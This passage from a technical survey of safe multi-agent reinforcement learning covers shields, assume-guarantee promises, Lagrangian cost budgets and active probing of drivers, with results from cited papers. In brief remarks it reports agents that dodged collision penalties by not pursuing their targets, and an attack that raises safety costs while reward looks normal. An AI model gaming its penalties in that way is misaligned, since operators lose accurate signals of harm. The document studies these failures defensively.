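| Gap | B may do anything | B only waits or backs up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Back up | Wait, back up |
| 2 or 3 | Wait, back up | Go, wait, back up |
| 4 or more | Go, wait, back up | Go, wait, back up |

### What to assume about the other agent

The middle column is safe against any B, whether it is stubborn, still learning or malicious. But if B stops three cells away and stays there, A can only wait or leave. It can never push forward to see whether B would yield. If a trolley blocks A's way back to the lobby, W is empty, because a B that keeps coming will eventually reach A. In that case, no shield can protect against every response.

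An agent model lets A use a smaller assumed action set for B. If B has always waited or backed up at close range, A can drop "go" from the set, which gives the right-hand column. A may then push in at a gap of 2 or 3, and could learn a lot about B by doing so. But if the model is wrong and B comes forward, the robots collide at once from a gap of 2. From a gap of 3, A ends up in the state that the stricter shield had eliminated, and the robots collide one step later if B keeps coming. The shield has worked as designed in both cases, but its guarantee covers only the responses in the assumed action set.

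Observation alone can never justify ruling out an action by another agent. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build shields for a single agent from samples of its environment, with a confidence interval around each estimated probability. They note that even a large sample cannot prove that an unseen event is impossible. If B has yielded at all twenty meetings, a 95 per cent interval of this kind still includes refusal rates of up to 17 per cent. A common workaround is to assume a minimum probability for any event that can happen. If that minimum is 5 per cent and B does sometimes come forward, A has less than a 5 per cent chance of never seeing it do so in 59 meetings.

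Even this reasoning requires B to keep the same policy throughout those meetings. The meetings also have to include pushes, because a grim-trigger policy yields until the first push.

### Centralised and factored shields

A designer who controls all the agents doesn't have to guess what any of them will do. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) presents a centralised shield that checks the agents' joint action. If the action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and each agent whose action it changed receives a penalty. In the paper's example of a six-cell corridor, where the model tracks only the distance between two agents, one agent tries to move into a cell where the other is staying. The shield makes the first agent stay put and leaves the other's action unchanged.

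ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tried to prevent collisions with penalties alone. With independent Q-learning, in which each agent ignores the others, raising the penalty did not reliably eliminate collisions, and agents took longer to reach their targets. On two of the four maps, some agents learned to avoid the penalty by not going to their targets at all.

They then tested shields with CQ-learning, a method in which agents consider each other only where conflicts arise. Two agents crossed each map, earning 100 for reaching the target and losing 1 per move and 30 per collision. The table gives evaluation results after 1,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs.

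| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, centralised shield | Reward, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

There were no collisions on any map with either kind of shield. The centralised shield also raised the reward on three of the four maps. The MIT map results are weaker evidence for shields than they look, because independent Q-learning without a shield had no collisions there in evaluation and earned a reward of 77.3, more than any method in the table.

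The program could not compute centralised shields for more than two agents on these maps. Factored shields avoid this problem by dividing the map into blocks, each with its own shield. To cross a border between blocks, an agent must request to leave one shield and join the next, and it stays where it is unless both shields allow the move. These requests take time, which is one reason agents with factored shields sometimes receive less reward.

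ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested factored shields with four agents that had to cross paths without colliding. During 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one layout and 14,419 times in the other, while shielded agents never collided. In the layout with more collisions, the unshielded agents earned more reward. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) object that factored shields save much computation only when few agents ever meet. Both kinds of shield must also be able to override every agent, so the two robot manufacturers would have to agree to a common system.

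### Shields that rely on promises

If each agent has its own shield, and that shield must allow for any action by the other agents, safe teamwork can become impossible. Adalat and colleagues give an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns most from (1, 0). In the corridor, 1 would mean going and 0 yielding. Because choosing 1 is unsafe if the other agent also chooses 1, separate shields restrict both agents to 0. If the second agent commits to always choosing 0, the first can safely choose 1.

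Assume-guarantee reasoning uses such promises in a proof. Each agent guarantees some of its own behaviour and assumes that certain other agents keep their guarantees. Like a learned model, a guarantee reduces the set of actions that an agent assumes another might take, but here the other agent's shield enforces the assumption.

Brorholt and colleagues demonstrate this with a line of cars. Each car's shield must keep it from hitting the car in front, but no such shield exists for a car that may be hit from behind, because a collision in their model leaves both cars damaged and out of control. They therefore number the cars from back to front and build each car's shield on the assumption that the cars behind it keep their distance. The rearmost car's shield needs no such assumption. The argument isn't circular because no car's guarantee depends on a car further forward.

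If car 4 violates its guarantee and hits car 5, car 5 can no longer meet its own guarantee to car 6, and the proof fails for all the cars ahead. The proof still holds for cars 1 to 3, because their shields do not depend on car 4. In the corridor example, if A enters relying on B's guarantee to yield and B does not yield, A may have no safe action left.

Separate shields also take much less time to compute. For three cars, two of them controlled, and a maximum distance of 50 metres, a centralised shield took 78 minutes and separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, the centralised computation was less than 3 per cent complete after 12 hours. A single car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and Brorholt and colleagues reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

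They then trained the nine cars to follow closely, with a cost that grew with the distances between cars. Shielded cars trained one after another reached a cost of 26,435, compared with 71,871 for shielded cars that acted at random. The best policy from MAPPO, a standard multi-agent learning method, reached a cost of only 16,854 without a shield, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing. Most other MAPPO policies did far worse, often with costs over 100,000 because of penalties for unsafe states.

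Brorholt and colleagues wrote the promises by hand, whereas Adalat and colleagues search for them automatically and also allow circular promises, in which every agent relies on all the others. They avoid a circular proof by checking all the promises together. If any agent goes outside its own allowed actions, the guarantee no longer holds for the whole team.

In one test environment, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through, and the runner must always have a way back. Unless the other two promise to stay on their plates, a safe shield must keep the runner away from the doors. In three of the six environments, separate shields could not meet the chosen specification without promises. The program evaluated up to 12,001 sets of promises and proved up to 390 of them safe. During training, it chose among the proven sets according to how much reward the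 team earned.

### Allowing a small risk

Sometimes every action carries some risk, so no strict shield exists. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore use predicted probabilities of the other agents' moves instead of an assumed action set. They count how often each agent takes each route depending on roughly where the learner is, much as the simplest agent models do. For each of the learner's actions, a program then computes the risk, meaning the lowest probability of a violation in the next ten steps that the learner can still achieve after taking it. The shield allows action a if

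δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the risk of the safest action in s,

where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5, the learner may take up to twice the smallest available risk.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use an absolute threshold in their shield-building program, Tempest. It allows any action whose risk is at most δ and, if there is none, only the least risky action. A higher δ therefore makes Tempest's shield looser but makes Jansen and colleagues' shield stricter. The two rules can disagree about whether A may go:

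| Risk of waiting | Risk of going | Relative rule, δ = 0.5 | Absolute rule, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | Wait | Wait or go |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | Wait or go | Wait or go |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | Wait or go | Wait |

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, in which the learner collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The table shows the percentage of the 300 training games that the learner won.

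| Maze | Ghosts | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4 | 84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the learner. Looking further ahead would make errors in the predicted behaviour accumulate. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a fork-lift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16 to 71 per cent.

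Both thresholds apply to one decision at a time, because the calculation assumes the learner will act as safely as possible afterwards. A learner that takes an avoidable 1 per cent risk at each of a hundred decisions has a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevent this by tracking how much of the allowed probability of a violation is left, much as a cost budget limits expected harm. If the limit is 5 per cent and the next action has a 2 per cent risk of an immediate violation, only about 3.1 per cent is left for later actions if no violation occurs.

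### Tempest and games with several players

Jansen and colleagues treat the other agents as part of an environment with fixed probabilities, which B may not match while it is learning. The new version of Tempest, published in June 2026, can compute shields for stochastic multiplayer games. The designer lists the players that the shield controls, and the program assumes that all the others act together to cause a violation. Random events such as slipping keep their probabilities. The risk of an action is the probability of a violation when the controlled players act to minimise it and the others act to maximise it. Earlier versions lacked algorithms that guaranteed correct results for these games.

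Players take turns in Tempest's games, but a designer can still model a corridor in which both robots move at once by letting B move second, after it has seen A's choice. This matches the condition that A's action must be safe against every response.

Pranger and Könighofer tested a shield with a threshold of 0 on a grid where a learner had to reach a goal without a patrolling opponent catching it. Over five runs, shielded learners quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. Unshielded learners never learned to avoid it reliably, and it caught them throughout training. The shield protected against any move the opponent could make, although the opponent followed a fixed route. Even with full protection, the learner could reach the goal, but a grid has room to walk around an opponent, unlike a narrow corridor.

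### Objections and replies

**A shield needs a model.** *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) points out that complete and accurate models are rarely available, and proposes learning one from recorded behaviour. A rough model is often enough. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove that a shield against forbidden states still works if its model includes transitions that never happen, provided it leaves out none that do. By the same reasoning, the set of actions assumed for B can include extra actions that B never takes. Models can also leave out most of the detail. For one Pac-Man maze, Jansen and colleagues needed about 10¹² states to model safety, compared with 10⁵⁰ for the full game.

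Errors matter more when a shield depends on exact probabilities. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' experiments, shields built from simple estimates often missed the required safety level when sample sizes were small or moderate. Shields built from confidence intervals met it, but with very few samples the intervals were too wide to build a shield. These experiments involved a single learner, and the researchers leave games with several players to future work.

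**The computation quickly becomes too large as agents are added.** In a six-cell corridor where each robot has three actions, two robots have 324 combinations of positions and actions, four have about 105,000, and eight have about 11 billion. Factored shields, promises, and Jansen and colleagues' method of computing the risk from each opponent separately all reduce the computation, but each needs the problem to have some structure, such as agents that rarely meet or promises that someone can find. Tempest still lists every state, which limits it to small problems.

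**The shield may block the most informative actions.** In the corridor, a shield that guards against every response B might make never lets A test whether B yields at close range. Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening the shield when the learner stops making progress, then tightening it again. A could then push in after a long standoff, but it would take a risk that the original shield ruled out. Asking B's manufacturer for a promise about B's behaviour would be safer.

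In other settings, a shield helps the learner gather experience. In one of Carr and colleagues' mazes, a random agent crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield but survived for about 47 steps with one, long enough to reach the goal. In another of their tasks, the shield rarely blocked anything and hardly affected learning.

A shield also allows some harmful probes. The shield lets A enter the corridor when B is five cells away, because no collision can follow immediately. If B responds by never yielding to A again, A loses B's cooperation without coming near a forbidden state. A designer could add B's change of behaviour to the specification, but would then need a model of how B learns.

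**The learner may come to rely on its shield.** Carr and colleagues trained agents on six tasks for 5,000 episodes each. After the first 1,000 episodes, they removed the shield all at once in one version of the experiment and phased it out by applying it less and less often in another. The table shows the average number of violations per task.

| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
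| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

Phasing the shield out worked far better than switching it off, although it did not prevent every violation. However, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that in a two-player version of the game Snake, agents trained with a shield did worse without it than an agent that had never had one, even if they had lost 100 points for each blocked action. The results may differ because Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after the shield was gone, while the Snake agents had no chance to adjust. With a shield, all the Snake agents did about equally well. The simplest remedy is therefore to leave the shield on after training, which also protects against whatever B has learned in the meantime, as long as B's new behaviour stays within the assumed action set.

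## Keeping expected harm within a budget

Some harms are too common or too minor for a shield to block. If robot A could never delay a nurse, it could hardly use the corridor at all. For such harms, a designer can instead set a budget that allows some delays and light bumps but limits their expected total per episode.

### Separating cost from reward

A constrained Markov game adds a cost function c and a budget d to an ordinary Markov game. Costs are never negative, and J_C(π) is their expected discounted sum under the joint policy π. The agents look for the policy with the highest expected return J_R(π) among those with J_C(π) ≤ d. Some designers leave out the discount factor γ so that late harm counts in full. Nearly all the research concerns teams with a common objective.

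With individual constraints, each agent i has its own cost and budget dᵢ. With a team constraint, the joint action produces one cost, and the whole team shares one budget. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) argues for team constraints because a single collision can make a whole team fail. Individual constraints are easier to apply to large teams, since each agent can estimate its own cost from local information.

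### Turning the budget into a price

The usual way to learn under a budget is the Lagrangian method, which charges the agents for cost:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost. The aim is to find the policy that maximises L when λ is set, for each policy, to the value that makes L smallest. If a policy exceeds the budget, raising λ lowers L without limit, which rules that policy out. If a policy stays within the budget, its smallest L equals its return. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest return among those within the budget.

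A learning algorithm looks for it by alternating two steps. It changes the policy to raise L, then changes λ to lower L. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a downward step of size η gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d)).

Suppose the budget is 5, the measured cost is 12 and η is 0.1. The multiplier rises by 0.1 × (12 − 5) = 0.7, say from 0.5 to 1.2. If entering the corridor early adds 3 to the robots' reward and 4 to their expected cost, its net value falls from 3 − 2 = 1 to 3 − 4.8 = −1.8, and they learn to wait. If the cost then drops to 2, the multiplier falls by 0.3 per update. After two updates it is 0.6, early entry has a positive net value again, and the cost goes back up.

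*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which one neural network, called a critic, estimates future reward and a second critic estimates future cost. The policy shifts towards actions with a high A_R − λA_C, where A_R and A_C are the extra reward and extra cost of an action compared with the policy's average in that state.

The method works only if there is a Lagrange multiplier at which the best policy also solves the original problem. For a single agent, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that replacing the constraint with a penalty loses nothing if the agent can choose from a general enough class of policies. A team whose members decide independently may have no such multiplier. Suppose two robots earn 10 by carrying a bed through a corridor together, but block it for 10 minutes if either of them enters, and the budget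 is 5 minutes on average. If they decide independently, they do best by each entering with probability 0.29, which earns 0.86 on average. But L is highest when both always enter if the multiplier is below 1, and when both always stay out if it is above 1. If both could act on the same coin flip, they would enter together half the time and earn 5 on average.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that this gap disappears for cooperative teams if the set of policies is convex and certain other assumptions hold. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, warn that the gap can remain when each agent has a separate policy, so they use the Lagrange multiplier as a training signal without relying on it to find the best solution.

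### Why agents exceed the budget while they learn

The multiplier rises only after the agents have done the harm. Suppose it starts at zero and the robots give up a harmful habit only when it reaches 2.8. If the measured harm is 12 at each update, this takes four updates, and the measurements exceed the budget by a total of 28. If each measurement is an average over 100 episodes, the total excess across all the episodes is 2,800.

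A larger step shortens this period but can push the penalty weight too high. Shmueli and Shperberg compared several penalty weights in a simulated battle between two sides of eight soldiers. They measured harm as the number of soldiers the team lost. If enemies remained at the end, the team's survivors normally counted as losses too, so the maximum harm was 8. The budget was zero.

| Price of cost | Average cost | Battles won |
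|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned from measured cost | 2.05 | 95% |
| Always 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Always 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

At a price of 5, the agents avoided combat, never won and incurred the maximum cost.

Adding up K Lagrangian updates shows that the average measured cost exceeds the budget by at most (λ_K − λ₀)/(ηK), where λ₀ and λ_K are the first and last multipliers. If λ has risen from 0 to 3 after 1,000 updates with η = 0.1, the average excess is at most 0.03. But Shmueli and Shperberg point out that this does not limit the number of episodes that break the budget, because later episodes under the budget can offset early ones over it.

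A measurement of harm applies only to the policies that produced it, so, like an outdated agent model, it becomes inaccurate when other agents learn and change their policies. Suppose A and B each go at half of their meetings, independently, so that they block each other at 25 per cent of them, and the budget allows 40 per cent. A calculates that it can go at 80 per cent of meetings, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. B calculates the same. If both make the change, they block each other at 64 per cent of meetings.

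MACPO, a standard method for constrained teams, avoids this by updating agents one after another, with each update taking the earlier ones into account. Once A had moved to 80 per cent, B would stay at 50. Two competing manufacturers could do this only if they agreed on a training schedule.

Aydeniz and colleagues derive a limit on how far a team's cost can move in one round of updates. The new cost is at most the old cost, plus the estimated effect of one agent's own change, plus

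ν (D₁ + D₂ + …), where ν = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)².

Here Dₕ is the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence between agent h's old and new policies in any state, and A_max is the largest absolute value of the cost advantage. With γ = 0.9 and A_max = 1, ν is 360. If two robots each lower their probability of yielding from 50 to 43 per cent, each D is about 0.01 and the extra term is 7.2. When the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 10, so the bound guarantees very little even for small policy changes.

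### Keeping a constrained team exploring

A large penalty for harm can also stop agents from exploring. In some of Aydeniz and colleagues' tests, constrained agents stood still to avoid collisions and failed at their task. Designers often encourage exploration by rewarding randomness in the agents' actions, but random actions also cause collisions. Their method, E2C, instead rewards an agent for observations unlike those it has already had in the episode. In simple tasks, the bonus is 1/n for an observation that has occurred n times.

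The main tests used six to ten simulated rovers. Three or four of them had to reach a point of interest together, and each collision incurred a cost. E2C earned about as much reward as MAPPO, the standard unconstrained method, at about half the cost. The paper's figure of up to 50 per cent less unsafe behaviour comes from this result. A constrained version of MAPPO without the bonus had a slightly lower cost than E2C in one test but did much worse at the task. As the number of rovers grew, giving the team one shared budget worked better than dividing the same budget equally among the rovers.

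The agents share a reward critic during training, and the team version adds a shared cost critic. They do not communicate or build models of one another. Aydeniz and colleagues plotted costs throughout training as an average over the last hundred episodes, which can hide a single very bad episode.

They also tested E2C in three games against an adversary that was learning too. In two of these, the constrained baselines performed erratically while E2C reached high reward at low cost. In the third, all the methods did about equally well. This is some evidence that a budget can work alongside a learner from outside the team. But the bonus may be risky with such a learner. The first time B brakes hard, A observes something unfamiliar, so A would earn a bonus for provoking it unless the designer also counted hard braking as a cost.

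### Deciding which agent pays

A team cost measures how much harm the agents did together, but not which of them caused it. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots pushing a package past an obstacle. To clear it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If all three receive the same penalty for a collision, their corrections conflict and they get stuck.

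SafeDiSTL, published in October, splits the cost as follows:

1. Measure how badly the team violates its safety requirement at each step, for instance how far the package overlaps the obstacle.
2. Add to the episode's cost only when the violation exceeds the worst one so far. The total then equals the worst violation of the episode.
3. Use the equations of motion to calculate how strongly each robot's action at that step influenced the safety of the whole episode.
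4. Divide the added cost in proportion to these influences.
5. Train each robot on its own share, but update the multiplier using the full team cost.

If a collision adds 2 to the cost and the three robots' influences are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, their costs are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6, which still average 2.

Zheng and colleagues compared this method with MAPPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to MAPPO. The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which the package arrived without touching an obstacle.

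| Obstacles | MAPPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 35.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

The relative improvement is large, but even with one obstacle nearly two thirds of the attempts failed or were unsafe. Results were better in a simulated traffic network, where SafeDiSTL completed 71 per cent as many trips as MAPPO and cut the time above the congestion limit to 0.3 per cent of MAPPO's. MAPPO-Lagrangian controlled congestion about as well but completed only 42.5 per cent as many trips as MAPPO.

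The robots share critics during training, but do not communicate with or predict one another. Zheng and colleagues report safety only for the finished policies, so their results don't show how many collisions occurred during training. After one bad collision, any milder collision later in the same episode adds no cost. The influences measure the size of a robot's effect but not its direction, so a robot steering the package away from the obstacle can be assigned as much cost as one pushing it into the obstacle. The calculation also holds the other agents' actions fixed, so if A's push leads B to swerve into a wall, A's share of the cost does not include the effect of its push on B's decision.

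### Agents that warn one another

A warning can prevent harm that would otherwise be penalised only afterwards. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, February 2026) trains each agent to predict from its own observations whether it will incur a significant cost within the next eight steps. If the predicted risk is high enough, the agent posts a message to a shared blackboard with a summary of its state, its intention, the risk and a signal about yielding. Other agents read up to three such messages before they act. The agents also share critics during training, and a multiplier enforces the budget.

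Co2PO was tested on four tasks in which the agents control different joints of one simulated robot and incur a cost when it moves too fast. The cost budget was 25.

| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Co2PO |
|---|---|---|
| Best return within budget, average | 1,593 | 1,709 |
| Final cost, average | 1.5 | 12.3 |
| Highest cost at any checkpoint, by task | 3–4 | 126–154 |
| Test episodes over budget, by task | 0% | 29–45% |

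The paper's summary gives an even higher average peak for Co2PO, 231. Co2PO earned about 7 per cent more reward, but only by often breaking the budget during training. It took between 1.6 and 2.8 million steps to find a policy within the budget. Patel and Truong say that they aimed for safety at deployment and that such peaks may be unacceptable in some real systems. These figures also leave out the harm from exploratory actions, because they come from separate test episodes during training in which agents always took their preferred action.

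The warnings helped. On one of the four tasks, removing the blackboard lowered the best return within budget from 1,468 to 1,365, and removing the agents' training in predicting hazards lowered it to 566. In two harder tasks where agents had to navigate among hazards, no method met the budget.

*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does not use a central trainer. Each agent has its own budget and multiplier, and its policy depends on its neighbours' states and policy parameters. Each agent also estimates the other agents' parameters and multipliers, and updates these estimates through messages from its neighbours. In effect, each agent has a model of the others that they help to keep up to date. Each agent estimates returns from rewards sampled in its neighbourhood, without a shared critic.

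Dai and colleagues tested this in a simulated wireless network with 25 transmitters. A transmission fails if another transmitter uses the same access point at the same time, and each transmitter has a discounted budget of 3.56 transmissions, equivalent to transmitting about 36 per cent of the time. All the methods started over budget. Over 16 runs, the distributed method was the first to get within budget and achieved the highest return. The plots cover all of training but show an average constraint value, which would not reveal one transmitter that kept exceeding its own budget. Dai and colleagues prove that the policies approach a point where small changes no longer help, but add that this point may still violate the constraints.

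### Practising on imagined episodes

Agents can do less harm in training if they need fewer real episodes. Shmueli and Shperberg's method, CA-MAMBA, learns a simulator of the whole team, including its costs, and trains the policies mostly on simulated episodes. The agents share critics and exchange messages about their last actions and internal states. On a typical battle task, MAPPO-Lagrangian needed ten to twenty times as many real steps to match both CA-MAMBA's cost and its win rate.

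The simulator underestimated the team's safety cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in the two settings for which the paper gives a figure. CA-MAMBA therefore sets the multiplier from real episodes. In the eight-against-eight battle, this lowered the average cost from 2.49 to 2.05 without increasing the number of battles lost.

Shmueli and Shperberg measured costs during training, which can reveal budget overruns that evaluating only the final policy would miss. In one robot task with a budget of 25, the average cost was 17.4 after a million steps but had been as high as 83 at 800,000.

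| Method | Do agents predict one another? | Messages | Shared critic | When safety was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2C | No | No | Yes | Throughout training |
| SafeDiSTL | No | No | Yes | At the end |
| Co2PO | They predict hazards and share intentions | Yes | Yes | In tests during training |
| Distributed primal-dual | They estimate each other's policies from messages | Yes | No | Throughout training |
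| CA-MAMBA | Through a learned simulator of the team | Yes | Yes | During training |

All five need teammates that train together or exchange information. A delivery robot that meets a competitor's robot can still penalise its own measured safety cost, but it has to treat the other robot as part of the environment.

### Costs that look lower than they are

The policy learns from estimated costs, which tend to be too low. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trace this to a single agent looking for the action with the lowest estimated cost when it is over budget. The agent therefore favours actions whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four, so it averages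 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages almost exactly 8.

Gao and colleagues compared two established methods' estimates of harm with the true harm averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found that the methods significantly underestimated it in several environments. Dangerous actions with high rewards then appear to fit within the harm budget, which helps explain why agents keep exceeding it during training. Their solution stores states in which harm occurred and raises the estimated harm of similar states. It reduced violations in navigation and speed-limit tasks while earning about as much reward as other methods.

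The experiments involved only one agent, but there are reasons to expect the problem to be worse with several. Two robots with three actions each have nine joint actions, so a search for the lowest estimated cost has more chances to pick an action whose cost is underestimated. The cost of pushing in also depends on how B responds, which A may have seen only a few times. The memory of dangerous states used by Gao and colleagues would become outdated if B learned to behave differently in those states.

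Setting the multiplier from measured costs corrects for only some of the critic's errors. If the critic estimates every cost at half its true value, doubling the multiplier compensates, but if it misses the cost of one action, no multiplier will discourage that action. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a case of this kind in which the multiplier grows without limit and the policy stays unsafe.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, October 2026) shows that an attacker can make teams trained under safety constraints incur much more safety cost while their task reward looks normal. An operator who watches only completed deliveries could miss this, so safety costs need separate monitoring after training as well as during it.

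### What an average cap permits

A policy that meets its budget exactly can still do serious harm. With a budget of 5 per episode, robots may incur no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 500 in the next. Many cost functions also don't reflect how severe the harm is. In Aydeniz and colleagues' definition, each step has a cost of either 0 or 1, so a scrape counts as much as a crash. With their discount factor of 0.9, a collision at step 50 counts only about 0.5% as much as one at the start.

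Harm can also fall mostly on one agent. Patel and Truong, like Shmueli and Shperberg, define the team's cost as the average over its members. If one of four robots has a cost of 20 and the others have none, the average is 5. Giving each robot its own budget of 5 would rule this out, but individual budgets protect only those whose costs the designer measures separately. For example, a single budget for delays to all hospital staff could let the robots delay the same ward every day.

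A budget allows an agent to make risky probes but limits how often. If pushing in carries a 2 per cent risk of a collision and the budget is 0.01 expected collisions per episode, A can push in once every two episodes. The budget doesn't require the probe to be informative. Like a shield, it also doesn't cover lasting changes in B's behaviour unless the designer has accounted for them.

Designers can reserve budgets for minor, frequent harms and use a shield for severe ones. In the hospital, a shield could keep the robots from touching people, while separate budgets limited delays and light bumps between robots. Each kind of harm needs its own multiplier, because with a single combined budget, the robots could offset more bumps with fewer delays.

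## Probing drivers and robots within a physical safety margin

In traffic, a probe can be a very small movement. Suppose a car needs to change lanes ahead of a driver who may or may not make room. As long as the car stays in its lane, cautious and aggressive drivers both drive straight on, so watching them reveals little. If the car edges towards the lane marking, their reactions will probably differ. Say a cautious driver slows down with probability 0.8 and an aggressive one with probability 0.1. If both types are equally likely at first, one slow-down raises the probability that the driver is cautious from 50 to 89 per cent. If the driver speeds up instead, the car can usually still move back.

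### One action, two purposes

Engineers use the term dual control for choosing actions that both move a system and reveal something about it. The planner has to weigh progress, information and the risk of a collision. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, used a simple score:

H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λr.

Here b is the car's belief, the probability it assigns to each kind of driver. The term r rewards progress and collision avoidance, and λ sets their weight relative to information. The entropy H = −Σ b ln b measures uncertainty. It is 0.69 when two kinds of driver are equally likely and 0.35 when one has a probability of 89 per cent, so the slow-down above scores the difference, 0.34.

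Unlike the value of information, this score rewards the car even for information it has no use for, such as whether a driver is paying attention when the car is going to let that driver pass anyway. The score also treats collision risk as one term in a sum, so a large enough gain in information can outweigh the risk, which a strict safety constraint would not allow.

Most of the planners described here are model-based. The designer supplies equations for how vehicles move and how each kind of driver reacts, and an optimiser searches for the best actions over the next few seconds. The car takes the first action, observes the result and plans again, a routine called model predictive control. Two designs, a Gaussian-process method from 2020 and the Deception Game from 2023, use reinforcement learning instead.

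### Restricting actions by uncertainty

In *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes*, Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh (2020) consider robots that cannot communicate, such as rovers exploring Mars. A place may be unsafe for a single rover because the ground is too low to get out of, or unsafe for two rovers at once because they would collide.

For the first danger, each rover uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every place an expected value and a standard deviation. The standard deviation shrinks as the rover takes measurements nearby. The rover enters a place only if the expected value minus a multiple of the standard deviation is above a threshold and the rover can get back to places it already considers safe. With a threshold of 0 and a multiple of 2, a place with an expected value of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6 fails the threshold test, because 1 − 1.2 is negative.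 If nearby measurements cut the standard deviation to 0.2 and leave the expected value at 1, the place passes.

To handle the second danger, the rover has to predict what the others will do. It assumes they pursue the same reward and explore by a mixture of two common rules, one favouring actions that look good and the other favouring actions that might turn out to be good. It estimates the value of their actions by Q-learning and fits the mixture to their observed moves. It then uses this model to make a cautious estimate of the probability that an action avoids a collision. In the experiments, an action passed if this estimate was at least 0.7, which allows an estimated collision risk of up to 30 per cent in a single step. If no action passes, the rover takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, however high that is.

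Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh simulated a rover among 19 others that did not try to avoid danger. Their method was safer than three versions of Q-learning and earned more reward. When the task was to map the terrain, it was much safer than a method designed for a lone rover but visited slightly fewer new places. It also did better than Q-learning with penalties when two simulated quadcopters had to carry an item together.

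The rover learns about the other agents only by watching them, and never picks a move to see how they respond. Because it looks just one step ahead, it can enter a position from which a collision is unavoidable. A shield built by elimination would have ruled out that position.

### From nudging to merging

Sadigh and colleagues made the car probe other drivers to tell attentive ones from distracted ones. They learned a model of driving from demonstrations in a simulator and created a distracted version by giving collision avoidance less weight. The planner then looked for manoeuvres that the two models would react to differently. The car nudged into the next lane, braked slightly in front of a following car and inched into an intersection, though nobody had programmed these manoeuvres.

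Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in the simulator, either watching the road or playing a game on a phone. Probing identified whether they were distracted more accurately than passive observation did. When the evidence suggested that a driver was distracted, the car moved back into its lane, braked less or backed out of the intersection. But the car had to move into the driver's path to get this evidence, which is most dangerous when the driver is distracted.

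Watching alone can also mislead. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second but was following an autonomous car that began at 20. When the car only watched, it estimated after 50 seconds that the driver wanted to go at 19.86, because its own speed was holding the driver back. Its estimate was 23.56 when it alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing, in which it chose the actions it expected to change its belief about the driver most.

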